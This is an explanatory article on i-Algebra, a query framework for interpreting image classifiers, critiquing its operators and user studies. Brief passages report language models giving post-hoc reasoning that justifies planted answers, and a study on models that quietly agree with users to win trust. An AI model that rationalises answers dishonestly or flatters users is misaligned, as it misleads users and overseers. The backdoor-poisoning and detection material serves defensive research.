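# i-Algebra: Ting Wang's framework for interactive interpretation of deep neural networks

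## Why one fixed explanation was thought too little

i-Algebra is a research prototype for querying image classifiers about their decisions. Five computer scientists built it: Xinyang Zhang, Ren Pang, Fenglong Ma and Ting Wang, all then at Pennsylvania State University, and Shouling Ji of Zhejiang University in China. They posted a preprint of *i-Algebra* (2021) on 22 January of that year, and the final version came out in May in the proceedings of AAAI, one of the large annual conferences on artificial intelligence. When a neural network labels a picture, the usual explanation is one more picture, with the pixels that mattered lit up. i-Algebra offers five operations instead, which a user combines into queries, much as one would query a database.

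### A truck, its label and its map

A *classifier* is a neural network *f* that assigns an input, here an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Two of the three user studies in *i-Algebra* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) used CIFAR10, a public collection of small labelled colour photographs in ten classes, including "truck", "deer" and "frog". The classifier takes each photograph as 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each) and outputs a score for each class. When "truck" scores highest, nobody can tell why by reading the network's millions of learned weights.

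An *attribution map* is a picture that shows how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's output. Bright wheels and a dark sky would mean that the wheels contributed most. The method that produces the map is the *interpreter*. In the paper's notation, the interpreter is a function *g* and the map is *m* = *g*(*x*; *f*), where *m*[*i*] is the importance of the *i*-th feature of the input *x*. The interpreter is separate from the classifier and runs after the decision, on one input at a time. Two interpreters can give different maps for the same truck and the same classifier.

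Measuring contribution also requires a reference point. The interpreter that Zhang and colleagues use as their example measures contributions against a *baseline input*, a neutral image such as an all-black one. A pixel gets credit if the score for "truck" rises when its real value replaces the black one. With an all-black baseline, a pixel that is already pure black changes nothing when it is restored, so it scores exactly zero, even if it belongs to the tyre that makes the object look like a truck.

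The paper also deals with two kinds of sabotage. An *adversarial input* is one that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker changes the truck's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, in whatever direction raises the score for "deer", until the classifier labels the truck "deer". The classifier itself is unchanged. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by corrupting the training data with pictures that carry a chosen pattern. The trained model then misclassifies inputs with that pattern. Zhang and colleagues show trucks with such a pattern that their classifier labels "deer". It still labels trucks without the pattern correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

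People had good reason to hope that attribution maps would help here. If a model classifies an image of a truck as "deer" and the map highlights a small square in the corner, a person reading the map has a good idea of where to look next.

### Four questions for a single picture

According to the paper, most interpretation systems give explanations that are "ad hoc, one-shot, and static". The user gets one map per input and cannot ask anything further. Zhang and colleagues give four examples of what a user might still want to know.

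- How does a feature's importance change if other features are present or absent?
- How does it change over the stages of the network?
- What do two inputs have in common that leads to similar predictions?
- What sets two inputs apart, so that the predictions differ?

This could sound like a request for more pictures, a matter of convenience. I-Algebra's case is stronger than that, because a fixed map can lack the information altogether. A toy example (it is not in the paper) makes the point for absent features. Suppose that a truck has only two features, wheels and a cab. A strict classifier gives "truck" a score of 1 if both are visible and 0 otherwise. A lenient one gives 1 as soon as either is visible. Now measure importance by the Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect on the output when it is added to random subsets of the other features. With two features, that means adding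 the wheels half the time to an empty picture and half the time to a picture that already has the cab:

- strict classifier: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½
- lenient classifier: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

By symmetry the cab also gets ½ in both cases, so the two maps are identical, and a reader can't tell from the map which classifier produced it. To find out, one has to black out the cab and compute again. Adding the wheels then raises the lenient score by 1 and leaves the strict score unchanged.

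A Shapley map also doesn't show what happens at each stage of the network. A deep network has a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, but a Shapley map depends only on which final output goes with each input. Two networks that agree on every possible input would therefore have the same map for the truck, even if their layers did quite different things. The map doesn't help a user who suspects that the processing goes wrong halfway through.

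The case against a single fixed explanation is a little weaker for pairs of inputs, because a user can compare two maps side by side. For two trucks that may be enough, since both maps highlight the wheels, which probably explain the shared label. It works less well for a truck and a deer. Each map compares its picture with a black baseline, so the truck's map explains why the output differs from the output for a black square, but the user wants to know why it differs from the output for the deer. If both pictures show the same stretch of road, with the same pixel values, the road may matter a good deal relative to black, but it cannot explain the difference between the two outputs.

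The argument for an algebra, meaning a set of operations that users can combine, rests on the paper's remark that the answer to one question may prompt the next. Someone who finds a bright corner in the map of the mislabelled truck might want to zoom in on it, check whether it already stands out at an earlier layer, and then compare the picture with one of a truck that the classifier got right. Four extra buttons could meet the needs described above, but no designer can lay out every such sequence in advance.

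It is harder to say how much users wanted this in 2021. Zhang and colleagues state that users "often desire to know more", but they give no survey or interviews in support. To support their claim that existing systems have poor usability, they cite their own earlier paper, which is about security. Some earlier tools were already interactive. Their related-work section lists tools from 2016 by Krause, Perer and others for exploring how a model's output depends on its input, and Errudite, a 2019 tool by Wu and colleagues for analysing a model's errors. Zhang and colleagues criticise only "most" existing systems, so their complaint seems fair.

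### The plan behind the paper

The idea of an "interpretation algebra" is older than i-Algebra. It appears in the description of a project that Wang led with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Penn State's record of the project, *III: Small: Usable Interpretability*, gives its dates as 26 August 2019 to 31 March 2024. The award was for $330,432, and Grantome, a database of research grants, lists Lehigh University as its first recipient.

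Wang planned a framework called RIDDLE that would be reliable, interactive and debuggable, with a task for each property.

Reliability meant defending against tampering with explanations. Wang proposed to look for weaknesses in existing interpreters, find their root causes and develop countermeasures. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) follows the same three steps in the same order, and shows that an attacker can forge the explanation along with the prediction. Its first version dates from 2018, before the project began, so the concern about forged explanations came before the algebra, and this part of the plan continued work that had already produced its main result.

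i-Algebra is the interactive part. The project description calls for an algebra with which users can build their own analysis tools and so avoid the "one-size-fits-all" challenge, and the same phrase turns up in the paper, quotation marks included. The authors never mention RIDDLE by name, but with wording this close there is little doubt about where the paper belongs.

It is less clear whether i-Algebra meets the "debuggable" goal, Wang's call for techniques that let users "localize and fix" a model's defects. Two of its user studies come close. In one, workers decide which of two disagreeing classifiers is right about a picture. In the other, they check an automatic tool's verdicts on which training pictures an attacker has corrupted. Both tasks are ways of finding a fault. The fix would be to retrain the model on the cleaned data, which Zhang and colleagues describe but did not do in the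 study.

The interest in corrupted training data had its own funding. *i-Algebra* acknowledges three NSF awards, and the NSF's record of *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* lists the same three award numbers. One of the awards is for a second project of Wang's, on models that developers assemble from other people's pre-trained parts. Penn State's description of that project, *CAREER: Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models*, warns that an outside attacker or the model's supplier might embed hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger.

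RIDDLE reflects Wang's view of what interpretability is for, though other researchers may want something else from it. He describes interpretability as "a bridge to understand and control the DNN behaviors" (a DNN is a deep neural network). On this view, an explanation is a tool, and it is good if it helps someone do a job better, such as spotting a doctored picture. That would explain why the group tested i-Algebra by giving people tasks and recording their accuracy and speed.

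Someone who wants a true account of how the network works could object to that test. A map might help people reach the right answer while misdescribing how the classifier reached its own, or it might be accurate but useless to people. Wang's first aim, resistance to forgery, partly answers this objection, because a person who relies on a forged explanation has no control. But an interpreter could be hard to attack and still give wrong explanations.

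### From image classifiers to language models

Wang is now an associate professor of computer science at Stony Brook University in New York. His university page says he was previously at Zhejiang University as an undergraduate, Georgia Tech for his doctorate, and Penn State. "Decision-Making Transparency" is still one of his three stated research themes, along with security and privacy. He leads the ALPS Lab (Algorithmic Learning, Privacy, and Security), which lists Zhang and Pang as former members. Both have since gone to Amazon.

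Much of the group's recent work is on language models. Some of it continues the security research, including a 2026 paper with a familiar title, *GraphRAG under Fire*, on Stony Brook University's publication list. Two other papers are more closely related to i-Algebra.

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. (The first-named Wang is Yuhui Wang, a member of the lab; Ting Wang is the last author.) The steps read like an explanation of the answer, and the paper tests whether the answer really comes from them. The group added a misleading cue to the end of a model's written reasoning, for instance that a reliable expert favours answer B, and checked whether the final answer switched. Separately, they trained the model to memorise a wrong answer to a question and checked whether it gave that answer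 regardless of the steps.

Both kinds of interference changed some answers in every setting, so the written reasoning and the memorised answer each influence what the model answers. Sometimes a model produced the planted answer with a chain of steps that led neatly to it, which Wang and colleagues call "post-hoc explanation". This was more common in models that had learned to reason by imitating another model's output than in those trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and it was less common in larger models. As with attribution maps, the concern is that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The rates don't measure how often an untouched model argues backwards from a memorised answer, because the researchers planted the wrong answers by repeatedly training the models on them.

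The other paper is about trust, which the i-Algebra studies did not measure. Yuan Sun of the University of Florida and Wang presented *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) in April 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. They had 224 people in the United States chat with a language model about self-driving cars. The model's tone was either complimentary or neutral, and its opinions either shifted towards the user's or stayed balanced.

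When the model was complimentary, participants rated the balanced version as more authentic than the agreeing one, by 4.03 to 3.55 on a seven-point scale. When its tone was neutral, they rated the agreeing version higher, by 4.09 to 3.71. Higher ratings for authenticity went with more trust. Sun and Wang think this could allow manipulation, since a neutral-sounding model that quietly agrees with its users could earn more trust than it deserves. However, the effect accounted for only around 2% of the variation in the ratings, and participants hardly noticed the difference in tone, scoring the flattering model 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81.

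## The five operators and the query language

All five of i-Algebra's operators build on one function, φ(*x*; *b*, *f*), which takes an input *x*, a baseline input *b* and a classifier *f* and returns an attribution map. Zhang and colleagues specify what each operator should do but leave the choice of interpreter open. The details below apply to the version they work out, which uses Shapley values.

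### Identity: the ordinary map

The identity operator is φ itself. Write *f*(*S*) for the classifier's score on a composite picture that has *x*'s own values for the features in a set *S* and the baseline's values everywhere else. For an input with *d* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ(*x*; *b*, *f*) = (1/*d*) × Σₖ E[*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

The sum runs over the set sizes *k* = 0, 1, …, *d* − 1, and E is the average over all sets *S* of size *k* that exclude feature *i*. The result is the Shapley value of feature *i*, which gives every set size equal weight.

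The subtraction requires *f* to return a number, but the paper introduces *f* as a function that returns a class. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, take *f* to be the score of one class, and i-Algebra's formulas make sense only on that reading. They call the construction Baseline Shapley and list its properties, three of which matter here: the contributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), a feature that the model never uses gets zero, and the map of a sum of two models is the sum of their maps.

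The operators are easy to check by hand on a small model, which is not from the paper. Let *f* = *x*₁·*x*₂ + *x*₃, with input *x* = (1, 1, 1) and baseline *b* = (0, 0, 0). Feature 3 adds 1 to the score whatever else is present. Feature 1 adds 1 if feature 2 is already present and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5, and feature 2 averages 0.5 for the same reason. The map is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 1), which sums to 2, the value of *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*).

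The Shapley value splits the point that features 1 and 2 earn together between them. Deleting each feature in turn and measuring how far the score falls would take much less computation, but it gives both features full credit for that point. Deleting any one of the three features lowers the score from 2 to 1, so this method gives (1, 1, 1), which adds up to 3 when there are only 2 points to explain.

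Merrick and Taly (2019) point out in *The Explanation Game* that the exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of features. The toy model has 8 such sets, but a CIFAR10 photograph, with 3,072 numbers, has 2³⁰⁷². In practice, programs add the features in a sample of random orders and average the results, so real maps are estimates and satisfy the equalities below only approximately.

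The map also depends heavily on the values used to replace absent features. Merrick and Taly give the example of a model that recommends an applicant to a moving company only if he is male and a good lifter. For the same successful applicant, four published methods that differ only in how they fill in absent features give "male" scores of 0.028, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.375. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common choices: random values from the data, values that fit the features still present, and values that follow the causal structure. A fixed baseline of zeros is simpler, but it can produce results like the black tyre's score of zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that such a baseline can give counterintuitive results because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary.

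### The queries

Users use the operators through a language modelled on SQL, the standard query language for databases. It is declarative, so users state which map they want without specifying how to compute it. In the table, the second input for join and anti-join is *x*′ = (0, 0, 1).

| Operator | Query | Result on the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `select * from f(x)` | (0.5, 0.5, 1) |
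| Projection onto features 1 and 3 | `select * from f(x) where w` | (0, 0, 1) |
| Selection at layer l | `select l from f(x)` | none (the model has no layers) |
| Join with equal weights | `select * from f(x) join (select * from f(x'))` | (0.25, 0.25, 1) |
| Anti-join | `select * from f(x) left join (select * from f(x'))` | (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5, 0) |

The keywords may confuse people who know databases. In SQL, the list after "select" picks columns, which database theory calls projection, and "where" picks rows, which it calls selection. i-Algebra reverses these. Its "left join" also matches SQL's only loosely, since SQL's keeps every row of the first table and needs an added filter to become an anti-join.

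### Projection and selection

With projection, the user draws a window *w* on the picture and gets the importance of the features inside it. The formula is the same average as before, except that the sets *S* come only from inside the window and the number of features in the window replaces *d*. Features outside the window stay at the baseline and score zero.

Narrowing the window can change the values of the features inside it, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as zooming in. On the toy model, feature 1 drops from 0.5 to 0 when the window covers features 1 and 3, because its partner, feature 2, is now blank. The resulting map, (0, 0, 1), shows the same zero for feature 2, which gets it by definition because it lies outside the window, and for feature 1, which gets it because it made no difference to the score.

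Projection also produces strange pictures, because it blanks most of the image. With a window of 8 × 8 pixels on a CIFAR10 photograph, at least 960 of the 1,024 pixels are black in every composite that the classifier scores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to this kind of substitution in general. The model has learned little about such inputs, so its scores depend on how it happens to extrapolate, and so does the explanation. The identity operator has the same problem, but some of its composites are nearly complete photographs, while none are under projection with a small window.

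One could instead leave the pixels outside the window at their real values. On the toy model that gives (1, 0, 1), since feature 2 is now always present and feature 1 always contributes its point. So feature 1 gets a full point when the user measures what the window adds to the rest of the picture, but nothing when the user measures what the window does alone, as i-Algebra's projection does.

Selection is for following importance through the network. An intermediate layer has no class score, so there is nothing to divide among the pixels. Zhang and colleagues therefore cut the network after layer *l*, connect that layer straight to the output layer, and retrain the linear connections between the two. If *f*ₗ is the shortened network, the selection map is φ(*x*; *b*, *f*ₗ). They tried it on ResNet50, a widely used image network, with *l* = 2, 3 and 4, and observed in sample pictures that the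 maps gradually concentrate on the main object. (ResNet50 has 50 layers, so these numbers presumably refer to its large blocks.)

However, *f*ₗ is a different classifier from the full network, and it may misclassify the truck as a deer when the full network gets it right. Its new output weights will also pick up any information at layer *l* that helps predict the labels, whether or not the original network uses it later. For example, if the map for layer 2 highlights the road under the truck, the shortened network relies on the road, but the full network may discard that information a layer later. I-Algebra's selection maps are therefore decent evidence of what information is available at a layer, but weaker evidence of what the network does with it. This is a serious limitation for a user who wants to know which stage of the network has gone wrong.

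### Join and anti-join

Join takes two inputs of the same class and is supposed to highlight the features that matter to both. It is a weighted average of their two maps:

*x* join *x*′ = ε × φ(*x*; *b*, *f*) + (1 − ε) × φ(*x*′; *b*, *f*)

Because the join averages two maps, it is a poor test of what the inputs share. In the toy example, *x*′ = (0, 0, 1) has the map (0, 0, 1), so features 1 and 2 contribute nothing to it, but the join still gives them 0.25 each, half of their value for *x*. Zhang and colleagues write only that a large value "tends to indicate" importance for both inputs. Taking the smaller of the two values for each feature would give (0, 0, 1), which does show what is shared. *MaskSearch* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for searching stored attribution maps with a similar operation, an intersection that keeps a pixel only if its value exceeds a threshold,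 such as 0.8, in every map.

Neither version helps if the object's position differs between the two pictures. Join compares pixel 500 of one picture with pixel 500 of the other, so two trucks with wheels in different places produce a map with two sets of wheels.

Anti-join is for inputs of different classes. It seems to me the best of the five operators, judged by how well its formula fits its purpose.

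It replaces the baseline with the other input and returns a pair of maps, φ(*x*; *x*′, *f*) and φ(*x*′; *x*, *f*). A stretch of road identical in both pictures now gets exactly zero, as feature 3 does in the toy example. Merrick and Taly provide a justification by showing that a Shapley map against a range of reference inputs is an average of comparisons with single references, and that each comparison explains why the model gave this output rather than the reference's.

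The second map of the pair adds no new information if both maps use the same class score. The first map starts from *x*′ and brings in *x*'s values feature by feature, in every possible order. The second goes through the same steps backwards, so every gain becomes an equal loss. The maps are therefore exact negatives, here (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5, 0). The second map would add something new only if it used a different score, say "truck" for the truck and "deer" for the deer. The formula uses the same *f* for both maps and doesn't specify a class.

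A more serious problem affects the variant for one input and two models, *f* and *f*′, which the first user study applies to classifiers that disagree. According to the text, it computes the difference between a feature's contribution to *f* and its contribution to *f*′, but the formula in both the preprint and the published version averages *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*′(*S*). If *f*′ = *f* − 1 in the toy model, every feature contributes the same to both models, so the true difference is (0, 0, 0). The printed formula adds 1 to each contribution and gives (1.5, 1.5, 2). Even for two identical models, it returns the ordinary map, (0.5, 0.5, 1), instead of zeros.

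The formula is easily fixed by subtracting one model's map from the other's, which is equivalent to computing the map of *f* − *f*′ because the map of a sum is the sum of the maps. The error may be a simple misprint, and the prototype may compute the difference correctly, but the published maps come without the numbers needed to check this.

### Combining operators

Projection gives the same result as setting every feature outside the window to the baseline and then running the identity operator, because a feature that equals the baseline can't contribute. So projection changes the first argument of φ, anti-join changes the second, and selection changes the third. Join is the only operator that works on attribution maps that have already been computed.

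Zhang and colleagues' main rule for combining operators is that projection and selection commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. One changes the picture and the other changes the network, so either order produces the map of the blacked-out picture under the shortened network. The query that combines them is `select l from f(x) where w`, which workers in the second user study used on suspect images.

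Other combinations have restrictions. A user can apply one selection after another only if the second layer is no later than the first, because a network cut at layer 3 no longer has a layer 4. Join and anti-join can't be combined with each other. A chain of anti-joins can take three inputs and should show what sets each apart from the other two, but the paper's formula covers only pairs. Zhang and colleagues also mistakenly write that join combined with selection finds the "most discriminative features" of two inputs, which is the purpose of anti-join.

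In mathematics, an algebra is usually closed, meaning that an operation produces the same kind of thing it takes in, as when adding two numbers gives a number. i-Algebra isn't closed, because it takes in pictures and produces maps, and projection, selection and anti-join can't take a map as input. A user therefore can't write a query that finds the brightest region of a map and projects onto it, and has to look at the map and draw the window by hand.

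Zhang and colleagues group the possible sequences of queries into three kinds of analysis:

- In drill-down analysis, the user applies projection and selection repeatedly to find the part of the picture, or the stage of the network, behind a decision.
- Comparative analysis uses join and anti-join to set an input against one or more reference inputs.
- What-if analysis means changing the input, for example by blanking, replacing or rotating part of it, and comparing the maps from before and after. The language has no keyword for the change itself, so the user has to make it before running the query.

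Drill-down and what-if analysis can give very different scores for the same feature. In the toy model, if the user zooms in on feature 1 alone, it scores 0, because it has no effect without its partner. If the user blanks feature 1 and keeps the rest, the model's score falls from 2 to 1, a loss of 1. The identity operator gives feature 1 a score of 0.5, halfway between the two. All three numbers are correct, but a user who reads them all as "the importance of feature 1" will be confused.

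### Later query languages for models

The concern that motivated i-Algebra has since appeared in database theory. In *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, Grohe (2026) argues for replacing fixed kinds of explanation with a flexible language in which users can refine their queries as they go. Several such languages now exist, and most have firmer mathematical foundations than i-Algebra but handle simpler or smaller models.

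The tool most similar to i-Algebra is REASONX, which State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) designed for decision trees. These trees classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. REASONX's algebra is closed, meaning that every operator returns a set of linear constraints (conditions such as *x*₁ + *x*₂ < 5) that the next query can use directly. One operator collects the conditions under which a tree predicts a given class, another combines sets of conditions, and others discard impossible combinations, keep only chosen features or minimise a distance.

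Their running example is a tree that predicts class 0 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ < 5 and class 1 otherwise. The input (2, 2) falls in class 0. If a user asks what would change the class with *x*₁ fixed, the answer is *x*₂ ≥ 3. If the user adds a second tree with a threshold of 6 and asks for a change that works on both, the answer is *x*₂ ≥ 4. i-Algebra's faulty formula was meant to handle this kind of question about two models, and here the answer is exact. The user can also leave *x*₂ unspecified at the start and reason about a group of inputs at once.

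REASONX works on tables of data, and State and colleagues call an extension to images "non-trivial". To explain a neural network, it needs a decision tree that imitates the network, so its answers are only as good as the imitation. On a standard income data set, a three-level tree reproduced about 92% of the original model's predictions. State and colleagues have not yet run a user study of REASONX, whereas i-Algebra has been tested in three.

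*SQL4NN* (Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2025) takes the database idea more literally by storing a neural network in two tables, one for its nodes and one for the weighted connections between them, which users query in ordinary SQL. They can run the network on an input, check a property for all possible inputs (for instance, that a speed controller never goes above 70 mph), or find connections with weights close to zero. They can also remove a hidden unit and see how the output changes. This studies the inside of a network more directly than i-Algebra's selection does, because the rest of the network keeps its original weights.

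The attribution maps in SQL4NN are cruder. Gerarts and colleagues set each input to zero in turn and record the change, the quick method that gave (1, 1, 1) on the toy model. Even so, the full query for a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels was too slow for live use on a laptop, and they had to run the 784 evaluations separately. They demonstrated the check for all possible inputs only on networks with a single input and one hidden layer. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *Query languages for neural networks*, that for networks of a fixed depth, an idealised form of SQL can express every query about the network's input-output behaviour that uses only linear arithmetic.

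In *ExplAIner*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) present a logic-based language for querying models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. It can express the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. If the toy model answers "yes" whenever its score is at least 1, that set is just *x*₃ = 1, which is enough whatever the other values are. A Shapley map doesn't provide such a guarantee. Arenas and colleagues prove that FOIL, an earlier language, can't express this query even for decision trees. They also prove that, for decision trees and certain logic circuits, any fixed query in the new language needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a standard program for logical puzzles. Zhang and colleagues prove nothing comparable about what i-Algebra can express or how long its queries take.

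MaskSearch, the system with the stricter intersection, searches a database of finished maps for pictures worth examining, such as all chest X-rays with fewer than 10,000 important pixels in the lung area. i-Algebra has no such search, and its queries produce maps for inputs that the user has already chosen. The two would work well together, since a user could find suspicious pictures with MaskSearch and then examine them one by one with i-Algebra.

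## Debugging models: two user studies

Zhang and colleagues tested i-Algebra with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Two of the three tasks were ordinary debugging, and the third was spotting adversarial inputs.

For each task, 50 workers completed 1,250 assignments, an average of 25 each. They received instructions about the goal and the query language, and worked in small batches to limit fatigue. *i-Algebra* describes them as "qualified" but doesn't specify the qualifications. It also doesn't explain how Zhang and colleagues divided the workers between i-Algebra and the fixed-map condition, in which workers see ordinary attribution maps. If the same people did both, practice could explain part of any improvement.

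The results come without error bars or significance tests, but this matters little for large gaps between the conditions. As a rough calculation (not in the paper), suppose that each condition had 25 workers who each judged 25 pictures. The score of a worker who guesses between two answers varies by about 10 percentage points, and the average of 25 such workers varies by about 2. A gap of 3 points between the conditions could then easily be luck, but a gap of 15 points could not. There are more serious doubts about what the studies compared.

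### Which of two classifiers is right?

For the first study, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on CIFAR10, both using VGG19, a standard 19-layer image network. The models gave different labels to 946 of the test photographs. The first was right on 261 of these, the second on 565, and neither on the other 120. The test used 50 photographs, 25 that the first model had labelled correctly and 25 that the second had. Workers had to pick the correct prediction.

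In the fixed-map condition, workers saw each model's ordinary map. With i-Algebra, they saw the two-model anti-join (the operation whose printed formula is faulty), which is meant to highlight the features behind the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues observe that the highlighted features tend to look more sensible to a person when the model is right, and workers presumably used this as their clue.

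With i-Algebra, accuracy rose by "around 30%", and it rose for both models' correct pictures. The paper gives no underlying figures, only a chart with a scale that ends at 0.7, but this is enough to narrow down what the 30% means:

- If it means 30 percentage points, accuracy with i-Algebra was at most 0.70 and accuracy with fixed maps at most 0.40. A coin would get 0.50.
- If it means a relative gain, accuracy with fixed maps was at most 0.70 / 1.3 = 0.54, and the gain was at most 16 points.

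The relative reading is much more plausible. It still implies that workers with ordinary maps did little better than guessing.

Such low scores are odd, because a person who sees a photograph and the labels "deer" and "cat" can usually tell which is right without a map. The paper's sample figure prints the labels, but Zhang and colleagues don't state whether the workers saw them. Photographs on which two networks disagree are probably harder than average, and at 32 pixels across they are blurry. Even so, the study lacks an obvious benchmark for how well people do with the photograph and the labels alone.

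The paper is also inconsistent about speed. The preprint's introduction reports that workers with i-Algebra needed over 29% less time for this task, but the results section reports no significant change in response time. The results section is probably more reliable, since it discusses the measurements directly and describes the unchanged time as a good result for a slightly more complicated interface.

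This task didn't test interaction either. The query was the same for every picture and had no layer or window to choose, so the comparison was between kinds of map. The study may show that a map of the disagreement is better than two separate maps, but it can't show that people benefit from asking their own questions. Few studies of the period separated these effects. Thu Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu surveyed 53 papers in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) and found only one that evaluated the interface rather than the whole system.

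The balanced sample makes the task cleaner but less realistic. Among all the disagreements in which one model was right, the second was right in 565 of 826 cases, or 68%. (The paper gives the total as 824, but its two counts add up to 826.) A developer who always trusted the second model would score 68% on these cases without looking at any maps, even though that model is only 3 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR10's 10,000 test photographs.

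Suppose that a worker with i-Algebra is right 65% of the time, whichever model is correct, and favours the first model on some picture. The chance that the first model is right is then

(0.32 × 0.65) / (0.32 × 0.65 + 0.68 × 0.35) = 0.47

so the developer should still go with the second. At 70% accuracy, the top of the chart's scale, the worker's opinion would just barely tip the balance. It would be more useful if the two models were equally good, or if several workers judged each picture.

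### Cleaning poisoned training data

In the second study, workers checked the output of an automatic detector. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor through corrupted ("poisoned") pictures in CIFAR10's "truck" class, and then searched for these pictures with a method called *spectral signature*. It works in four steps:

1. Feed each picture in the class to the trained network and record the activity in the second-to-last layer, a long list of numbers.
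2. Subtract the class average from each list.
3. Find the single direction in which the lists vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Flag every picture that lies more than 1.5 standard deviations from the centre along that direction.

The idea is that poisoned pictures share a pattern to which the network reacts strongly, so they should stand apart from the clean ones. Here they did not:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
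|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 654 | 702 |
| Not flagged | 399 | 3,574 | 3,973 |
| Total | 447 | 4,228 | 4,675 |

Zhang and colleagues call the detector "fairly inaccurate", but it did worse than random selection. Only 48 of the 702 pictures it flagged were poisoned, or 6.8%, compared with 9.6% of the whole set. Flagging 702 pictures at random would have caught about 67 poisoned ones. The detector would still be worse than random if the table's rows and columns had been swapped by mistake. It flagged 15% of the pictures, and about 13% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so it may have picked out only the extremes of ordinary variation.

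Workers then used i-Algebra's selection operator, which shows a picture's map at a chosen layer, to correct the detector's mistakes. Most took less than 50 seconds. Of the pictures they called poisoned, 61% were (a precision of 0.609), and they caught 63% of the poisoned pictures (a recall of 0.634). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.622. Accuracy was 0.586, so the introduction's claim that workers corrected "over 60%" of the detector's mistakes is slightly too high.

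These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many of the pictures were poisoned. The paper doesn't report this, but it follows from the other numbers. Let *p* be the poisoned share:

- Workers caught 0.634*p* and missed 0.366*p*.
- They called 0.634*p* / 0.609 = 1.041*p* poisoned in total, of which 0.407*p* were false alarms.
- Their errors come to 0.366*p* + 0.407*p* = 0.773*p*, which must equal 1 − 0.586 = 0.414.

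So *p* is about 0.54. A worker who answered "poisoned" every time would have a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 2 × 0.54 / 1.54 = 0.70. The workers who used i-Algebra had a lower F1 score, 0.62, but a higher accuracy, 59% against 54%. By the same arithmetic, they called 63% of the poisoned pictures poisoned, but also 47% of the clean ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, though not well enough to clean a data set.

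The study had no comparison condition, so even this modest ability may not have come from i-Algebra. A backdoor pattern can be visible to the naked eye, and workers might have done as well with the plain photographs.

It is also doubtful that such a review would improve the data. Zhang and colleagues report how many of the detector's mistakes the workers corrected, but not how many correct verdicts they would have overturned. The detector classified 77% of the pictures correctly, mostly because most pictures are clean. A reviewer who checked every picture and was right 59% of the time would make the result worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest reviewing only the uncertain cases, between 1.25 and 1.75 standard deviations from the centre. But the detector is so poor that the pictures it missed could lie well outside this range. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, around nine in ten unflagged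 pictures fall below it, probably including most of the 399 that the detector missed.

### Do explanations help people judge a model?

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, had already found that ordinary maps can do harm. Their study, reported a few months before the *i-Algebra* preprint, used the same platform but did include a condition without maps. They were also at Penn State and thank Ting Wang for his support. Hua Shen helped to build and evaluate *i-Algebra*, according to the preprint's acknowledgments.

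Shen and Huang showed workers photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct labels, and asked them to guess each wrong label from five options. In one condition, workers also saw five attribution maps from three interpreters for each photograph. Accuracy was 0.73 with maps and 0.81 without, although maps should make a classifier's mistakes easier to predict if they reveal how it works. Most workers had taken part in both conditions, so Shen and Huang repeated the experiment with 200 new photographs and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was lower in both conditions this time, at 0.63 with maps and 0.73 without. The difference between conditions was statistically significant in both experiments.

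Most of the drop in accuracy with maps came from two kinds of mistake. When the classifier had confused things that look alike, participants' accuracy in the second experiment was 0.66 with maps and 0.84 without. People can often guess a look-alike from the photograph, so the maps may just have distracted them. When the classifier had probably relied on the background, accuracy was 0.41 with maps and 0.59 without. When it had used only part of an object, the maps seemed to help slightly (0.57 against 0.52), but this could be chance.

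This result supports i-Algebra's criticism of fixed maps but weakens the evidence for i-Algebra itself. If ordinary maps can lower people's scores by up to ten points, a new tool might beat them merely by being less misleading. The model-disagreement study can't rule this out.

Among later studies that tested interaction more directly, the closest to i-Algebra is Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...*, in which 18 machine-learning experts made 1,400 decisions about whether a classifier had named a bird correctly. One version showed a fixed explanation, with matching patches from similar training photographs. The other also let users choose which patches of the picture the classifier should use and see the new prediction, much like drawing a window in i-Algebra. The experts' accuracy was 72.7% with the fixed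 version and 73.6% with the interactive one, and the difference was not significant.

The breakdown suggests why interaction didn't help. When the classifier was wrong and its answer stayed the same after the user changed the patches, users judged it correctly only 53% of the time, compared with 65% when it switched to the right answer. A wrong answer that doesn't change can make the model look trustworthy, so an extra query may mislead the user.

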